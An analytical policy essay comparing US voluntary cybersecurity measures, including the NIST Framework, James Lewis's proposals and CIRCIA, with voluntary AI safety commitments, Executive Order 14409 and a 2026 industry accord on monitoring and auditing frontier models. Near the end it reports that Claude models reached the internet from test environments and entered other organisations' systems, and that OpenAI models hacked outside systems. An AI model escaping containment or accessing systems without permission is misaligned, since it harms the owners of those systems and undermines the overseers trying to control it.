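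Later in the same commentary, Lewis conceded that in 2012 neither DHS nor the country's understanding of cybersecurity was "mature enough" to justify regulation, though he thought the publication of the Framework and the creation of CISA in 2018 had changed this. This concession is a bigger problem for the trillion-dollar figure, which is best ignored. If regulation was premature until about 2018, the lack of a law can account for only roughly three of the nine years of avoidable losses.

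### Lewis's changing view of the 2012 bill

In 2012, Lewis asked the Senate to amend and pass the bill. By February 2015, he was calling its attempt to give one agency the power to regulate cyberspace one of its "most serious flaws". He now preferred the 2013 order, which left each industry to the agency already familiar with it. His criticism was a little harsh, since the bill would have allowed DHS to exempt well-regulated sectors.

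His confidence in DHS also varied. In CSIS's *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity* (2020), he opposed a proposal for DHS and the Defense Department to lead the certification of critical software, arguing that neither was a standards body and that NIST should do it instead. A year later he wrote that DHS had the capacity to regulate infrastructure in partnership with NIST and the sector agencies. These views are compatible because writing standards and enforcing them are different jobs.

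In April 2022, when NIST was preparing to revise the Framework, Lewis (2022), in *Additional Suggestions for a Cybersecurity Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, went further. He wrote that the bill's defeat was "probably the best outcome at that time", because DHS was not ready and there were no useful standards to enforce. He also thought there was a growing consensus that the time for mandatory requirements had come, and he sketched how they might work:

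1. A company certifies that it follows the revised Framework.
2. If hackers break in, it must notify the government.
3. The notice can trigger a review of whether the company had in fact followed the Framework.
4. If the reviewers find negligence, the government can hold the company to account, perhaps through a consent decree, a settlement in which a company accepts legally enforceable obligations.

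The scheme would cover only a limited number of facilities that provide critical services. Lewis hoped self-certification would spare them the expense of outside audits, since a company that certified falsely would risk being exposed after a breach.

A company that certifies falsely faces no consequences until hackers break in and somebody notices. A mobile communications firm told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, that the big gap between the Framework's top two tiers was perhaps causing many organisations to inflate their ratings. The Framework also lets each company choose its own targets, so a promise to follow it could mean almost anything. Lewis recognised this problem and asked NIST to write specific requirements.

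The scheme would begin to supply the evidence that Lewis had complained in 2015 was missing, though he did not mention this advantage. The certificates would show which companies claimed to follow the Framework, and the notices would show which of those companies hackers had broken into.

Lewis's views were mostly consistent. From 2012 to 2022 he wanted binding requirements for a small number of critical facilities, and from 2013 he wanted to base them on a short document from NIST. He changed his mind about whether the 2012 bill was a good way to impose them, and he gave sensible reasons. But he could not reasonably believe both that the bill's defeat was for the best and that it had cost a trillion dollars.

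### The industry reply

The Chamber sent NIST its own comments in 2022, mostly quotations from member companies whose views it did not necessarily endorse. The members liked the Framework because they could fit it to their own risks and budgets. A plastics company wrote that it should remain a guideline and not become "a regulation to be audited". An energy firm praised the Coast Guard, which between about 2017 and 2020 had largely avoided writing new rules for ports and had mapped its existing ones to the Framework. The Chamber itself warned policymakers not to exploit business support for the Framework to impose prescriptive rules on supply chains.

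One member, a security consulting group, also opposed audits but told the Chamber that some businesses adopt the Framework and then have "a false sense" that they are doing enough. The 2008 commission had made the same complaint about FISMA, so the danger can arise under both mandatory and voluntary rules.

The Internet Security Alliance made a more aggressive case in *A Zero Cost Path to American Cybersecurity* (2025). It used AI to compare federal cybersecurity regulations and found duplication in 76 percent of them. It estimated that redundant rules consume up to 40 percent of companies' cybersecurity budgets, or roughly $80 billion a year. Both figures are the alliance's own, and the $80 billion is a ceiling that assumes every company loses the full 40 percent. Overlapping rules also cost less than they seem to, because one security measure can satisfy several of them. If two agencies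 both require a second form of identification at login, a company only has to install it once, though it may have to prove compliance to each agency separately.

The complaint about duplication is still valid. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Lewis himself called it essential to streamline the growing burden of regulation. But duplication is a reason to merge rules, and even the alliance expected about 75 core regulations to remain after the merger.

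The alliance would then require agencies to reform or remove any rule if they could not show that its benefits justified its costs. It argued that no study had ever documented that cybersecurity regulations improve security. If so, mandatory rules, like the voluntary Framework, lack evidence of results. Applying a strict test now would probably remove good rules along with bad ones, because agencies lack the data on break-ins they would need to pass it.

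### The rules in late 2026

NIST released version 2.0 of the Framework in 2024. It is for organisations of every kind, not just critical infrastructure, and it adds a sixth function, "govern", which treats cyber risk as a matter for senior leaders. It also includes more guidance on suppliers and comes with examples of how to achieve each outcome. Lewis had asked for something aimed at boards of directors, and the new function partly meets that request. He had also wanted specific requirements that a later administration could make mandatory, but version 2.0 still leaves the choice of measures to each organisation.

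In *A Review of NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Teplinsky (2023) predicted that the revision would not fundamentally improve the country's security. She found the main document too general to implement and the technical references too difficult for most organisations without expert help. She also wrote that voluntary compliance had "largely failed", citing the Colonial Pipeline attack and reports that Chinese state hackers were inside American infrastructure. These examples show that companies remained vulnerable, but not how much worse things would have been without the Framework.

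Congress passed the incident notification law Lewis had asked for. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022, companies will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The detailed rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026*. Lewis's scheme was for a much smaller group, but reporting a breach is a far lighter duty than meeting a security standard.

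CISA missed an October 2025 legal deadline for its cyber incident reporting rule, and then a target of May 2026. Early in 2026 it announced public meetings on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal, as Mayer Brown (2026) reported. A shutdown at DHS caused further delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, most infrastructure companies can choose whether to tell CISA about a breach.

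Part of the work on the CIRCIA incident reporting rule has been to make it fit existing requirements. A federal council had reviewed 52 existing or proposed reporting requirements by September 2023, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

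TSA had to keep renewing its temporary pipeline directives, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule to replace them. EPA, by contrast, told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction that October after several states and industry groups sued.

In 2026 hackers attacked hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none at all, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig 2026). The attacks fit Lewis's claim that weakly regulated sectors are less secure, although many water utilities are also small and short of money. They fit less well with the 2008 commission's view that attacks on water stay local, since hackers can attack hundreds of towns in one campaign if the towns use the same unprotected device.

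Congress has two competing bills on water utilities' cybersecurity. One would give EPA direct authority over it, and the other would have the sector write its own standards through a body modelled on the one for the electric grid (Ampyx Cyber, *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*). The White House has meanwhile promoted a water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as a national blueprint (Geller, 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*).

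## Voluntary AI commitments compared with the cybersecurity record

Lewis does not seem to have published anything on AI companies' safety commitments, so the comparison between the record of those commitments and that of the Framework is not his. Two other CSIS scholars and a former White House official have come closer to making it.

Bill Whyman, a non-resident senior adviser to the Strategic Technologies Program, wrote in CSIS's *AI Regulation is Coming* (2023) that the United States was unlikely to pass a broad AI law in the next few years. He predicted a "patchwork quilt" of actions by agencies that already oversaw fields such as health care, finance and housing. He noted that many people saw voluntary rules as a stopgap, but he thought a divided Congress would probably not replace them with mandatory ones. Three years later, the federal government still relies on voluntary commitments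 from the companies that build the most capable models.

Michael Frank, then at CSIS's Wadhwani Center and not part of the program, cited a CISA scheme for sharing threat data as a warning in CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. Many companies had joined, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. Frank concluded that the good faith of leading AI firms should not rule out binding requirements to share information about risks. His model for a better scheme was aviation, where companies send incident reports to Mitre, a federally funded research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. But the aviation scheme is a partnership rather than a mandate, which suggests that good design can matter as much as compulsion.

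In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, and Afua Bruce were more hopeful about regulation. They argued against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, writing that cybersecurity had flourished under oversight. Their main example was "zero trust", a design in which a network treats every access request as suspect until it has checked who is asking. They credited NIST guidance, government purchasing and industry standards with encouraging it. Companies could ignore the guidance, so the example supports guidance backed by government purchasing at least as well as it supports mandates. They also praised the updated version of FISMA, the law whose original version the 2008 commission had used as its example of bad regulation.

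### The commitments, the review and the accord

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users identify AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

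The original commitments that applied to particular systems covered only models more powerful than any then available. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that this excluded GPT-4, the best general-purpose system at the time. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he had planned to sign a similar draft in May but decided against it over concerns that it would harm US competitiveness. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security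 Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-approval of new models. Obama's order asked regulators to report whether they had the authority to require more of companies. Trump's order doesn't ask any agency to consider binding rules for developers, though Congress could still pass some.

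Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, although the White House's later statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and tries to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense but creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

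The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

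The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. In his 2023 CSIS article, Whyman cautioned that auditors did not yet have full standards to test AI against. An auditor can still check whether a company's controls do what the company claims, but auditors at two companies may measure quite different things.

| | Executive Order 13636 and the Framework | 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14409 | 2026 accord |
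|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | NIST, after consulting industry | The White House, with the companies' agreement | The NSA sets the threshold; agencies design the review with developers | The signatories |
| **Who may decline** | Any company, unless its regulator makes the standard binding | Any company | Any developer | Any company |
| **Who checks** | Mostly the company itself | Nobody officially | Federal agencies, if a developer submits its model | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
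| **What follows a failure** | No penalty under the order | No penalty | No penalty for skipping the review | The board committee sees to repairs; no government penalty |
| **What outcome it measures** | None; it looks at how well companies implement the Framework | None | Models' cyber capabilities, not harm done | No common measure of harm |

On paper, the accord provides for more checking than the Framework, which lets a company rate itself. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, whereas Lewis's 2022 proposal would have required companies to report breaches to the government.

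### What companies did after 2023

The best evidence on compliance comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in documents the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

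The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information. These results roughly fit the public-good argument, which predicts that companies will do most where they benefit themselves.

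Security for model weights does not fit the pattern: the average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9 percent, but the company results it reports are consistent only with 17.) Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so even a purely self-interested company has a reason to protect them. The low average may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing their defences in detail would help attackers.

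The score could also err in the other direction. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents rather than press reports or outside analysis. They also gave several companies full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although those companies' models produce neither. The 53 percent is best read as a measure of how much the companies could show publicly.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. To find an effect, they would have needed scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed. Lewis had the same difficulty in 2015 determining whether the Framework had an effect.

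The accord's first deadlines have not yet passed. When they do, outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor found. The federal review under the June order will be even harder for them to judge because its tests are classified.

### Where the parallel holds

AI companies can opt out, as infrastructure companies could. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. The absence of some other companies matters little because they do not build frontier models. But Amazon and Microsoft both published frontier safety frameworks around the time of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

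Competition gives developers a reason to drop out later as well. If two developers finish similar models in the same week and one gives the government the full 30 days for review, the other could reach customers up to a month earlier. The disadvantage may be smaller, since a developer can use those weeks for its own testing, but a company that fears losing its lead might still skip the review.

The harm from a failure also falls partly on outsiders. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic was somewhat embarrassed, but the owners of those systems had to deal with the intrusions. The possible harm is also much greater than for most utilities. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that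 Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus. No company could compensate the public for a disaster on that scale, so its own expected losses would be a poor guide to how much it should spend on preventing one.

Both presidents used executive action where Congress had not passed a law. The next administration can undo such measures. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though he did not undo the companies' commitments. Those commitments never had an official monitor, so it would have been hard to detect a company that quietly stopped keeping them.

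### Where it breaks down

The most obvious difference is the number of companies. Federal agencies struggled to find out who used the Framework, partly because some sectors contained thousands of businesses. Wang and three co-authors assessed every signatory of the 2023 commitments. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor could examine each one in depth, and the companies can watch one another. Having so few companies makes a voluntary agreement more likely to work than the Framework was, but it would also make a binding rule easier to enforce.

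*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Both industries also have regulators that can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, so their record is evidence that voluntary bodies can help when they work alongside a regulator. Frontier AI companies have no federal regulator of this kind.

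That absence also removes the route to regulation that the 2008 commission preferred, in which an existing agency would turn industry practice into binding rules. In his CSIS article, Whyman counted about 50 independent federal regulatory bodies and argued that existing powers could address many AI risks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, can act against a biased hiring program. But these powers mostly cover particular uses of AI, and Whyman acknowledged that they leave gaps. The Federal Trade Commission might use its authority over deceptive practices against a company that lied about keeping its commitments, but that authority would not establish how safe a model has to be before release.

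Congress would therefore have to create an agency or give new powers to an existing one. Whyman warned that new agencies can become slow, expand their missions or fall under the influence of the companies they regulate. This resembles the problem Lewis later saw in the 2012 bill, which would have given DHS a job it was not ready to do.

Lewis also excused the delay because there were no useful standards to enforce in 2012. This reason is stronger for AI now than it was for cybersecurity then. By early 2013 he could cite the Australian data on four basic precautions, but nobody has comparable figures for the accord's four layers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, the EU's AI Act and companies' own frameworks, describes an emerging consensus on the broad approach but continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope.

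Immature standards justify delaying regulation only if someone is working to improve them. Obama's order gave that job to NIST, but the accord leaves it to six competitors, who might agree on practices they all already follow.

### Binding rules for AI

Supporters of binding rules doubt that companies will police themselves when safety conflicts with a product launch. They can point to a *New York Times* report, summarised by Basu, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The internal team the accord requires would not help much if executives could ignore it, although the team could also take its warnings to the board committee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Wildeford thought voluntary commitments were a better starting point than many people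 assume, but expected stronger measures to be needed soon.

The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president promoted this approach. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the accord's signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

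The investor Marc Andreessen, whose views Whyman summarised in 2023, dismissed much of the fear of AI as irrational. He also argued that large companies favour regulation because they can afford to comply and start-ups cannot. This is a reasonable objection to licensing, which Microsoft itself had proposed for some uses. It is a weaker objection to a rule covering only the most powerful models, since any company that can afford to train one can probably afford an audit.

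Whyman also had reservations about government approval before release. He compared it to the telephone network before the 1968 Carterfone decision, which let customers attach other companies' equipment, and contrasted it with the internet, where anyone can launch a lawful service without permission. The telephone network is not a close parallel, because its restrictions protected a monopoly's business as well as the network itself. But approval would still delay releases, and Whyman suggested that outside high-risk areas, developers might only need to notify the government beforehand.

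Some critics of cybersecurity regulation preferred to let injured parties sue. That would be difficult for AI under present law. In his CSIS article, Frank cited legal scholars who found no case in which a court treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not the company. Congress would probably have to define reasonable care before lawsuits could replace much regulation.

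Wang and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better. They recommended that future commitments state exactly what each company must do and what would count as proof, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Congress could require such reports before anyone agrees on a safety standard, much as the SEC required companies to report on their Y2K preparations.
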